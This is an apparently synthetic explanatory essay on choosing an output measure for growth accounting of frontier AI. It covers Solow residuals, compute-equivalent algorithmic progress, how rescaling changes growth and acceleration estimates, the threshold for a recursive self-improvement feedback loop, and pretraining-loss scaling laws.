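# Choosing an Output Measure for Growth Accounting of Frontier AI

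## What growth accounting needs from a measure of AI capability

Growth accounting is a method for explaining why output grows. It attributes part of the growth to larger inputs, such as more machinery or more hours of work, and economists usually interpret the rest as technical progress. Researchers have also applied the method to AI. Models improve partly because developers use more computation to train them and partly because developers find better ways to train. Separating these causes requires a measure of how capable a model is. Researchers use several such measures, which give widely different growth rates.

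### The Solow residual

The economist Robert Solow laid the method's theoretical foundation in a 1957 paper. He started from a production function, a formula that gives the output an economy can produce from stated amounts of capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. Output can grow because firms use more capital or labour, or because the formula itself shifts and the same inputs yield more. In growth rates:

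growth of output = (weight of capital × growth of capital) + (weight of labour × growth of labour) + residual

Each weight is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% and the other stays constant. Suppose an economy's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital by 3% and its labour by 1.5%, with weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour. Capital and labour then each account for one percentage point of growth, and the remaining point is the residual.

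Economists cannot observe the weights, so they infer them from spending. A firm that minimizes its costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same output. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, capital's share of costs therefore equals its weight. This inference depends on its assumptions. According to *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, the residual should not respond to shifts in demand, but in many industries it does, and the leading cause appears to be increasing returns and market power.

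The residual includes whatever the accountant left out or got wrong. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts that Solow used "technical change" to mean anything that shifts the production function, and that the economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". It is now usually called total factor productivity. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, splits the growth of US output per hour of work in this way and compares 2010–2019 with the years since 2023. The contribution of better equipment per worker rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year to 0.9, and that of a better-qualified workforce rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while the residual improved only modestly.

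### Training compute as the input

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the AI version in the same terms. Better algorithms are hard to observe, so researchers usually estimate them as the growth in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a finished model, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The conventional model is

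capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

and algorithmic efficiency is what remains after dividing capability by compute. The product on the right-hand side goes by the name of effective compute.

Spending shares provide the weights on capital and labour, but no market provides a similar weight for compute. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance by comparing small and large models that one developer trained with the same recipe. The residual then includes everything else, including new model architectures, better training data, and any error in the estimated weight.

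In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) works through a complete example with people's working time as the output. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, each with the help of one of thirteen language models or with none. Workers finished about 8.3% faster for each year later that their model was released. In a separate regression, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time. Since compute grew roughly sixfold a year, Merali credits it with 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points, and calls the remaining 3.5 "the Solow residual of AI production".

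The total is more certain than its split between compute and better methods. The compute estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, so chance alone could well have produced it. Newer models also tend to use more compute, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

Merali graded the work as well as timing it. On analytical tasks, models working alone scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute. People working with those models did not score higher as compute increased. If growth accounting used the assisted grades as its output measure, there would be almost no growth for compute to explain.

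### Why GDP has a unit and AI capability has none

Cars, haircuts and surgery have no physical unit in common, but each has a price, so statisticians can add them up in money and then take out inflation. If spending rises by 5% and prices by 2%, real output has risen by about 3%. Sytsma describes cases where this is hard. A new smartphone does things that the old one could not. Search engines and chatbots are often free to use, so they barely count towards measured output, and the output of a hospital or a law firm is difficult to count. When statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth. Hardly anyone disputes that real output should be measured in deflated money, only how to do so in cases like these.

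AI capability has no such price list. A model writes code, answers exam questions and translates, and there is no accepted rate for trading a gain in one against a gain in another. Even for a single skill, the pattern of progress can depend on the scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows with chess. An Elo rating, which ranks chess players by their results against each other, is a logarithmic measure of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A chess program that gains the same number of rating points every year is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its strength. Both descriptions are accurate, and it is unclear which one should count as progress.

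The same thing happens with language models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted one capability score per model to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The best models' score rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 points a year. They then matched the score to the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. On their fitted curve, a gain of 0.55 points goes with a horizon about 7.6 times as long. The same progress therefore adds a constant amount to the score each year but multiplies the task horizon by a constant factor.

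### Three questions

Researchers ask the accounting how large the residual is, what share of progress compute explains, and whether progress is speeding up.

The size of the residual indicates how fast models would keep improving if developers stopped adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. These range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small-scale pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) to a factor of ten a year for the whole process of building a model.

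Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that better algorithms contributed roughly as much as added compute to progress in image classification. They divided the credit using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms. Merali attributes 56% of the gain in working time to compute in the abstract but 58% in the closing discussion, which matches the underlying figures (4.8 out of 8.3).

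Forecasters use the share to ask what happens when one of the two sources of growth stops or accelerates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The observed growth of task horizons is too high for this scenario because some of it came from larger training runs, so the paper uses only the share it attributes to software.

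Whether progress is speeding up depends on the output series itself, before it is divided by anything. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a break in the trend of the best models' scores in April 2024. Scores rose by about 0.35 points a year before the break and 0.69 after. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. Their procedure also gave a false positive in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration, so the finding is suggestive at most.

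### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions we can draw from a number depend on the kind of scale it uses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales on this basis in the 1940s, and three of his types matter for growth accounting.

Placings in a race form an ordinal scale, which records order but not the size of the gaps. The winner may have finished a tenth of a second ahead of second place, and second place a full minute ahead of third. Renumbering the placings 1, 10 and 500 would lose no information. This is an order-preserving transformation, which keeps every ranking but may change the size of any gap.

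Celsius is an interval scale. Differences between temperatures can be compared, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is set at the freezing point of water and could have been set elsewhere. Kelvin and metres are ratio scales, on which zero means none of the quantity and "twice as much" makes sense.

Stevens's scheme has had critics from the start. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object mainly to using it to decide which statistical methods are allowed, and argue that people who use it this way have never dealt with the original criticisms. In growth accounting the scheme has a narrower use, which is to show what a claim assumes. Saying that capability rose by 15% assumes a ratio scale. A claim that progress has sped up compares two gaps,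 so it assumes at least an interval scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index illustrates the first assumption. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes it as a running version of the score that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), its scale is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, a rise of 15%. On the original scale of the Ho paper, GPT-5 in its high setting scores 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97, a rise of 46% or 35%. The difference comes from the scales, not the models. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary on both scales, and percentage growth depends on where the zero is.

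### Two ways to state the residual

Researchers report the residual in two forms that are often confused. The score residual is the yearly gain in the output index at fixed compute, in the index's own units, such as points. The compute-equivalent residual is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed result falls each year.

On an imaginary index, tenfold more compute adds 10 points when methods stay the same. Last year's best model scored 100. This year's used ten times the compute and scored 116. The extra compute explains 10 of the 16 points gained, and the score residual is the other 6. The compute-equivalent residual is the further increase in compute that would have added those 6 points under last year's methods, which is 10 to the power 0.6, or about fourfold a year. A developer with this year's methods can therefore reach a given score with about a quarter of the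 compute, and effective compute has grown by about 10 × 4, or fortyfold.

In symbols, with C for the index, T for training compute and k for the points gained per unit of log compute:

ΔC = k · Δlog T + Δb

Here Δb is the score residual, and with natural logarithms exp(Δb / k) is the compute-equivalent residual. Ho and colleagues estimated both from one dataset. They calculated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, or about 0.39 points for a tenfold increase in compute. The score residual was roughly 0.3 points a year, and the compute-equivalent residual was about sixfold a year.

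Both residuals are uncertain, the compute-equivalent one more so. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 points for the score residual and 1 to 50 times for the compute-equivalent residual. A smaller weight k leaves more points unexplained and also makes each unexplained point equivalent to more compute. With k from Llama 2 (0.20), the score residual is 0.26 points and the compute-equivalent residual is fourfold. With k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), they are 0.40 points and twentyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also reports that the compute-equivalent rate can change drastically with the choice of reference model.

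### The candidate measures

Each measure below has served, or could serve, as the output index. A natural unit here means one that has meaning outside the measure.

| Measure | What it records | Bounds | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting the next piece of a text; lower is better | Cannot fall below a floor set by the text's own unpredictability | Bits or nats (units of information) per token |
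| Benchmark accuracy | Share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right | 0 to 100%; guessing lifts the floor and faulty questions lower the ceiling | Share of that benchmark's questions |
| Log-odds (logit) | Logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong | None; undefined at exactly 0% and 100% | None |
| Elo rating | Standing inferred from head-to-head results | None; the zero is arbitrary | None, though a gap converts into odds of winning |
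| Combined index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index | One score per model, fitted to many benchmarks at once | None; zero and unit are arbitrary | None |
| Task horizon | Length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate | Above zero, no upper limit | Minutes or hours of skilled human work |
| Compute-equivalent units | Training compute that a reference method would have needed for the same result | Above zero, no upper limit | Arithmetic operations, or multiples of the reference |
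| Money or working time | Earnings or time of people who use the model, as in Merali's experiment | Time cannot fall below zero; earnings have no upper limit | Dollars or minutes |

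## Theory: which results survive a change of scale

Some candidate measures rank models identically but space them differently, such as accuracy and log-odds on the same benchmark. A chess player's Elo rating and underlying strength are related in the same way. Switching between two such measures changes some growth-accounting results but not others, and a short calculation shows which.

### What a rescaling changes

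Write the output index as

Y = F(x, t)

where x is the natural logarithm of training compute and t is time in years. Time stands in for everything except compute, so a later date at the same x means better methods. F_x, the k of the earlier formula, is the number of index points gained per unit of log compute, and F_t is the score residual. With x′ for the growth rate of compute, the index rises each year by

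Y′ = F_x x′ + F_t

Now replace Y by Z = f(Y), where f is any smooth increasing function, such as a square, a logarithm or an exponential. By the chain rule, f multiplies every small change in Y by f′(Y), the slope of f at the current level:

Z′ = f′(Y) F_x x′ + f′(Y) F_t

Both terms carry the same factor. It drops out of any ratio between them and stays in everything else.

| Quantity | On the index Y | On the index Z = f(Y) | Same on both? |
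|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Y′ / Y | f′(Y) Y′ / f(Y) | No |
| Score residual | F_t | f′(Y) F_t | No |
| Acceleration | Y″ | f′(Y) Y″ + f″(Y) (Y′)² | No, even the sign can change |
| Compute's share of progress | F_x x′ / (F_x x′ + F_t) | F_x x′ / (F_x x′ + F_t) | Yes |
| Compute-equivalent residual, in logs | F_t / F_x | F_t / F_x | Yes |

The growth rate is the least stable of these results. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, which work through a problem at length before answering. At a score of 150, that is a growth rate of about 9% a year. If capability is instead exp(ECI/10), it grows fourfold a year, and if it is exp(ECI), it grows by a factor of 1.2 million a year. All three measures rank the models in the same order.

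Whether progress accelerates depends on the curvature of f. If Y grows linearly, Y″ = 0, so the sign of f″ alone determines whether Z speeds up or slows down. Exponentiating a steadily growing index makes it accelerate, and taking its logarithm makes it slow down. A single series can be rescaled to show any pattern of acceleration or slowdown. For example, if a researcher relabeled each level of capability with the date a model first reached it, progress would be a straight line regardless of what had happened.

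Whether a forecast shows AI capability becoming infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% and rises by five percentage points a year. After ten years the score reaches 100% and its log-odds go to infinity, so the forecast meets their definition if capability is measured in log-odds, but not if it is measured by the percentage score.

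Claims about acceleration need at least an interval scale, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) explicitly assumes one. Its measure of capability aggregates performance over a family of tasks, and it treats two versions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Its results about growth and blow-up hold for all equivalent versions, but not under every increasing transformation f. Epoch AI mentions that it may revisit the ECI's two fixed points. Moving them would only multiply the index by a positive constant and add another constant, so the sign of acceleration would not change.

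A sudden break in a trend is a partial exception. If the pace of progress doubles overnight, f′(Y) is the same just before and just after, so the pace of Z doubles too. No smooth rescaling can remove a true kink. The break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 would therefore survive rescaling if progress really changed pace at that moment. But they found it by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and a series that merely curves upward would also give two lines of different slope. Rescaling can create or remove such curvature.

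### Isoquants

The quantities that survive have a standard picture in economics. An isoquant is a curve through all the combinations of inputs that yield the same output. Here the axes are log compute and date. Along an isoquant the index does not change, so

F_x dx + F_t dt = 0

and the compute needed for the same result falls by F_t / F_x log units a year. Rescaling the index relabels the curves and moves none of them, just as the contour lines on a map would stay in place if someone renumbered the heights in any increasing order.

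Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency in this way, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. A simple version uses the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By their account, better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure only requires checking whether a later model has matched GPT-2's loss, without deciding how much better that loss is than a worse model's.

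This also makes it possible to test for acceleration with only an ordinal scale. Effective compute grows at the rate x′ + F_t / F_x, and neither term depends on the scale of the index. Testing whether effective compute is growing faster than it did three years ago therefore requires good data on compute, but no assumption about the size of a capability point.

Compute's share hardly depends on the scale over a short step, but it does over several years of fast progress, because the cancellation is exact only for small steps. On the imaginary index of the earlier example, the best model gained 10 points from compute and 6 from better methods, so compute's share was 62.5%. If the index is rescaled to exp(Y/10), compute's share is 43% when the accountant adds the compute first and the methods second, and 79% in the reverse order. The compute-equivalent residual remains fourfold in every case,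 because the compute that last year's methods would have needed does not depend on the index.

These results assume that f preserves the ranking of models. If two indexes rank a pair of models differently, they are not rescalings of each other, and a gap between their compute-equivalent residuals may reflect a real difference in what they measure. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task horizons, so the two measures are nearly, but not exactly, rescalings of each other. The index must also still be rising, because once a benchmark reaches its ceiling, F_x and F_t are both zero and their ratio is undefined.

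In principle, a researcher could read isoquants directly from released models without estimating a slope. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check. They took a band of capability 0.3 points wide, found the first model in it with known training compute, and then looked for later models in the same band that used less. The yearly fall in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold across bands, with a median of about tenfold. They regard the method as quite unreliable, since each band holds only 6 to 12 models. Chance differences in release dates can also badly distort the estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one-month change over a year would imply an improvement of 5 to the power 12, or about 240 million-fold.

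### A slope from one level, applied at another

Most estimates therefore use the slope F_x. The factor f′(Y) cancels only if F_x and F_t refer to the same level of the index, but researchers often estimate the slope on one set of models and apply it to another. The estimate can then depend on the choice of scale.

The central figures of Ho and colleagues, a rise of 0.55 points a year and a slope of 0.168, show what can go wrong. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, then x′ = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50, and compute explains 0.168 × 1.50 ≈ 0.253 points a year. That leaves a score residual of 0.297 points a year and a compute-equivalent residual of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold a year.

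If we square the index and the best models stand at 2.5 on the original scale, the squared index rises by 2 × 2.5 × 0.55 = 2.75 a year. If the researcher measures the slope at the same level, the slope becomes 2 × 2.5 × 0.168 = 0.84. Compute explains 1.26 of the 2.75, which leaves a residual of 1.49, and exp(1.49 / 0.84) is again about 6.

Suppose instead that the only models with published compute are at level 1. The slope there is 2 × 1 × 0.168 = 0.336. Applying this slope to the frontier attributes only 0.51 of the 2.75 points to compute and leaves a residual of 2.24. With the same models, ranking and compute as before, the compute-equivalent residual is now exp(2.24 / 0.336), or about 800-fold a year.

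Squaring the index is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. The error can also go the other way, as the table shows for two scales that compress the top of the range.

| Index | Residual, slope measured at 2.5 | Residual, slope measured at 1 | Compute's share, slope measured at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 6-fold | 6-fold | 46% |
| Y² | 6-fold | 800-fold | 18% |
| √Y | 6-fold | 1.8-fold | 73% |
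| ln Y | 6-fold | 0.8-fold | 115% |

In the last row, the accounts credit compute with more than all of the progress, and methods appear to have got worse. The general formula is

log residual = ρ Y′ / F_x − x′

where Y′ and F_x are the values on the original index and ρ is the slope of f at the current level divided by its slope at the level where the researcher measured F_x. A mistake in ρ feeds into an exponent, which is why a factor of 2.5 in the slope becomes a factor of more than 100 in the result.

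A researcher can safely either measure the slope at the level where the best models now stand or use a scale on which the slope is the same at every level. Ho and colleagues take the second approach. Their model is a straight line in log compute, and they assume that better methods shift the line upwards without changing its slope. The definition of their index does not guarantee either assumption, and they acknowledge that the relationship might not be linear. The slope might also change because methods improve faster at one scale of compute than at another.

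Ho and colleagues estimate a much lower slope for Llama 3.1 than for the two earlier generations of Llama models. The drop could mean that extra compute achieved less under the newest recipe. It could also mean that a point at the top of the index represents more progress than a point lower down. The growth accounts would look the same in either case, but only in the first would the drop reflect a change in what compute achieves. Ho and colleagues could not explain the drop, and they trust the Llama 3.1 estimate less than the others.

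The slope at the frontier is hard to measure because data are scarce. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, training compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Small models tend to lack scores instead, because evaluators prioritize frontier models. Estimating a slope requires models of different sizes with both a score and a compute figure, so each gap reduces the sample.

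Ho and colleagues could use more data by fitting one slope through every model with a compute estimate. This would raise the slope from 0.168 to 0.22 and lower the compute-equivalent residual at the frontier from sixfold to 2.7-fold a year. The larger sample covers more levels of the index, but, as in Merali's regression, some of the gains from better methods would be counted as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues fitted the slope within each Llama family to avoid this.

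### The feedback loop and its 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use these quantities to ask whether AI could accelerate its own development with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their loop has three links. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, and algorithmic efficiency shows a self-sustaining acceleration if

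r × p × q > 1

Here r is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. p is the elasticity of research effort to capability, and q is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

They set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year. They assume that capability depends only on effective compute, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as 1% more compute, and they use the slope on compute as q. A regression of the ECI on the natural log of compute across models gives a slope of about 6.5 points per unit, or 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute. Defining capability as C = exp(ECI) makes this slope an elasticity, since the log of C is then the ECI.

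There is almost no evidence on p, so they solve for the value that would be needed, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, each additional ECI point adds about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when measured gains from AI in engineering work were not clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high. They also expect the gain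 per point to be rising, so the past average may understate the current gain.

According to a footnote in their paper, the size of q depends on how one normalises capability, but the product p × q does not. For example, let C = exp(ECI/10). Log C then rises by 0.1 for each ECI point, so q falls from 6.5 to 0.65 and the threshold for p rises to 1/0.65, or about 1.54. But p now measures the response to a unit of log C, which is worth ten ECI points, so the requirement is still about 0.154 per point. The estimate of p from Anthropic's survey also rises tenfold, from 0.087 to 0.87, so p × q is 0.56 on both scales.

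Efficiency triples each year and each unit of log efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, so better methods add about 7 points a year. When this is multiplied by the research effort gained per point, the points cancel. At 9% per point, better methods would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The effort behind that progress has been growing threefold a year, so the loop returns less research effort than it uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly expresses its conditions as ratios of growth rates, because its level of technology has no natural units.

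The same invariance holds for another way of estimating p. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a better model as equivalent to more copies of an older one, with the number of copies growing as C^γ. Then p is γ multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI models. Earlier estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 when C = exp(ECI). For p to reach the threshold of 0.154, running models would have to take up at least half of research spending. If γ is 0.15, p would fall just short even if all research spending went to running models. With C = exp(ECI/10), γ and the threshold are both ten times larger, so the required share is unchanged. The estimate of γ is weak because it is a ratio of results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

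The threshold does not depend on the normalisation, but it still depends on the slope, and the choice of slope affects more than q. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, compute adds nearly 10 ECI points a year at a slope of 6.5. Adding the 7 points from methods gives about 17, but Epoch AI's observed trend is 14. If the slope and the trend are both right, methods have contributed only about 4 points a year, and the threshold rises to 26% a point.

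The slope may well be too high, because it comes from a regression across models of all dates, which Ho and colleagues warn about. On their original scale, the 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 0.68 or 0.84, depending on the version of Sonnet. Their Llama slope of 0.168 therefore equals roughly 4 to 5 ECI points. With that slope, methods contribute 6.5 to 8 points a year and the threshold is 14% to 17%, close to the published figure. These conversions are rough, and growth in training compute since 2024 is uncertain.

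The footnote also needs to state the condition that applied to the squared index, that p and q refer to the same level of capability. Dividing the ECI by ten causes no mismatch because it multiplies every slope by the same number, but a curved normalisation changes the slope by different amounts at different scores. If capability is the ECI itself, q is 6.5/130 at a score of 130 and 6.5/150 at a score of 150. Combining the slope from 130 with a research response from 150 changes the product from 0.56 to 0.65. The error is small here only because both scores are far from the index's arbitrary zero.

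### Acceleration in capability itself

The condition r × p × q > 1 concerns algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit in compute saved. Cunningham and colleagues are mainly interested in whether capability accelerates, and for that they need a further term. With compute fixed, the growth rate of capability is q multiplied by the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Capability can therefore accelerate for two reasons. Algorithmic efficiency may be growing faster, or q may be rising. The extra term, which they call a superelasticity, captures the change in q:

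r × p × q + s / (1 − m) > 1

Here s is the percentage change in q when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and m is the percentage change in the pace of new algorithmic improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and research effort stays fixed.

Unlike the product p × q, this term changes with the scale. The table applies the same slope of 6.5 ECI points to four definitions of capability that rank models identically when scores are above zero.

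| Capability C | q at an ECI of 150 | s at an ECI of 150 | Growth rate of C when algorithmic efficiency grows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(ECI) | 6.5 | 0 | Constant |
| exp(ECI/10) | 0.65 | 0 | Constant |
| ECI | 0.043 | −0.043 | Falls |
| exp(ECI²/300) | 6.5 | +0.043 | Rises |

The extra term does not survive every change of scale, although it would seem to if we checked only the change from exp(ECI) to exp(ECI/10). Algorithms improve at exactly the same pace in all four rows, while capability growth is steady in two, slows in one and accelerates in one. The last definition is contrived, but the benchmark results don't rule it out.

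If capability is defined as the index itself, even moving the zero changes s. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at zero, with C = ECI − 130, changes s at an ECI score of 150 from −0.043 to −0.33. Under that definition, capability would accelerate only if algorithmic efficiency accelerated strongly.

Cunningham and colleagues put s close to zero because capability has looked nearly linear in log compute over many orders of magnitude, so q looks constant. This trend is in ECI points, and the spacing of those points comes from the curve that Epoch AI assumes when it fits the index. With a different curve, the same models could have shown a nonlinear trend and a nonzero s.

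This matters more the closer the loop is to its threshold. If the product were 0.56, terms as small as those in the table would not change the conclusion unless m were close to 1, but they could determine it if the product were near 1. In that case, two researchers could agree on every scale-free elasticity and still disagree about whether AI capability was accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that matters to the wider economy. They remark that broad capability could be defined by its economic value, which is one way to settle the scale. The superelasticity would then describe how a gain in algorithmic efficiency translates into money, and a change in it would have a real-world cause. They give an example in which the superelasticity turns negative. More compute and better algorithms might be enough for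 models to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a shortage of data held them back in other practical work.

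## Controlled training runs: pretraining loss as output

Released models differ in much more than compute, so estimates of the slope on compute that come from them are weak. A developer can instead train a series of models with one recipe and vary only the compute. Researchers usually record pretraining loss as the output of such experiments.

### Surprise at the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A token given a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one given 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Pretraining loss is the average surprise over a large sample of text. A loss of 2.40 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 9% on (geometric)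 average, and a loss of 2.10 means about 12%.

Loss is continuous, so it registers improvements too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. It also works for models of any size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that small and medium models score near chance on standard tests of school mathematics and programming, so their scores show no trend to fit a curve to. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on a single test also varies considerably between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), especially for small models.

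Loss also takes little extra work to measure, because training already produces it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a researcher can fit a curve to many small runs and forecast the loss of a much larger run before starting it.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on web pages. They varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from 768 to 1.5 billion, and the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying an input by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. When they divided compute optimally between model size and text, the exponent on compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered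 the loss by about 11%. Their formula lets loss fall toward zero as inputs grow. They noted that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero, but they saw no sign of this in their data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. They traced the lowest loss at each level of compute across all training curves, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitted a formula to the final losses. All three methods implied that model size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the extra compute into size. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one training schedule for all models, which made training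 on less text look less effective than it is.

To test their result, DeepMind researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. In growth accounting, this gain is close to a pure productivity residual, because compute stayed the same and the improvement came mostly from dividing it better between model size and training text, though the two models also used different optimisers.

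The fitted formula for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text was

L = 1.69 + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

If the developer always divides compute in the best way, the last two terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to

L = floor + a × T^(−γ)

where T is training compute and γ = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. The part above the floor is the reducible loss. At this exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

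### What has held up

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 404 existing training runs and 134 new ones. The results supported the power-law decline in loss, but not the assumption that model size and text contribute separate, additive terms. The formula was off by several percent for models that were very large or very small relative to their training text, because the benefit of a larger model depends on how much text it reads.

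Another of their tests is closer to what growth accounting needs. They sorted the 404 runs into 14 series, each with a constant ratio of text to model size. They then fitted the simple curve in compute, including its floor, to each series without the eight runs that used the most compute. The curves predicted the loss of those runs to within about 1% on average. The simple form therefore describes loss well when the recipe is fixed and the forecast does not extend far beyond the fitted runs.

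Forecasts become less accurate as they extend further beyond the runs used to fit the formula. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the formula fits the original data of Hoffmann and colleagues well when it can use all of them. Accuracy fell when they fitted it only to runs that used little compute and forecast runs that used up to 50 times as much as the largest of these. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that very small models lead to different projections from larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes.

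### The floor under the loss

Text is partly unpredictable. Almost any reader can complete "the capital of France is", but nobody can know which name a novelist will give the next character. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a positive loss, which the floor represents. Hoffmann and colleagues identify this floor with the "entropy of natural text".

Researchers infer the floor from the shape of the loss curve because nobody can measure it directly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true process generates language with known probabilities.

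The growth rate depends heavily on that inference. Suppose a developer trains three models with the same recipe, increasing compute by the same factor each time, and their losses are 2.40, 2.20 and 2.10.

| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor | Fall at the first step | Fall at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40, 2.20, 2.10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 40% | 33% |
| 2.00 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
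| 2.05 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 57% | 67% |

With a floor of 2.0, the reducible loss halves at each step and progress is steady. With a floor of 1.9 or no floor, progress slows, and with a floor of 2.05 it speeds up. The models and their ranking are the same in every row.

Under a power law, the reducible loss must fall by the same proportion at each step here, so a researcher who assumes one would choose a floor of 2.0. Steady progress then follows from the assumption and is not a finding. With a longer series, the researcher can test whether a single floor fits every run, but small errors still matter. If the middle loss were 2.21 instead of 2.20, the best-fitting floor would be about 1.95, and the last model's reducible loss would be 0.15 instead of 0.10.

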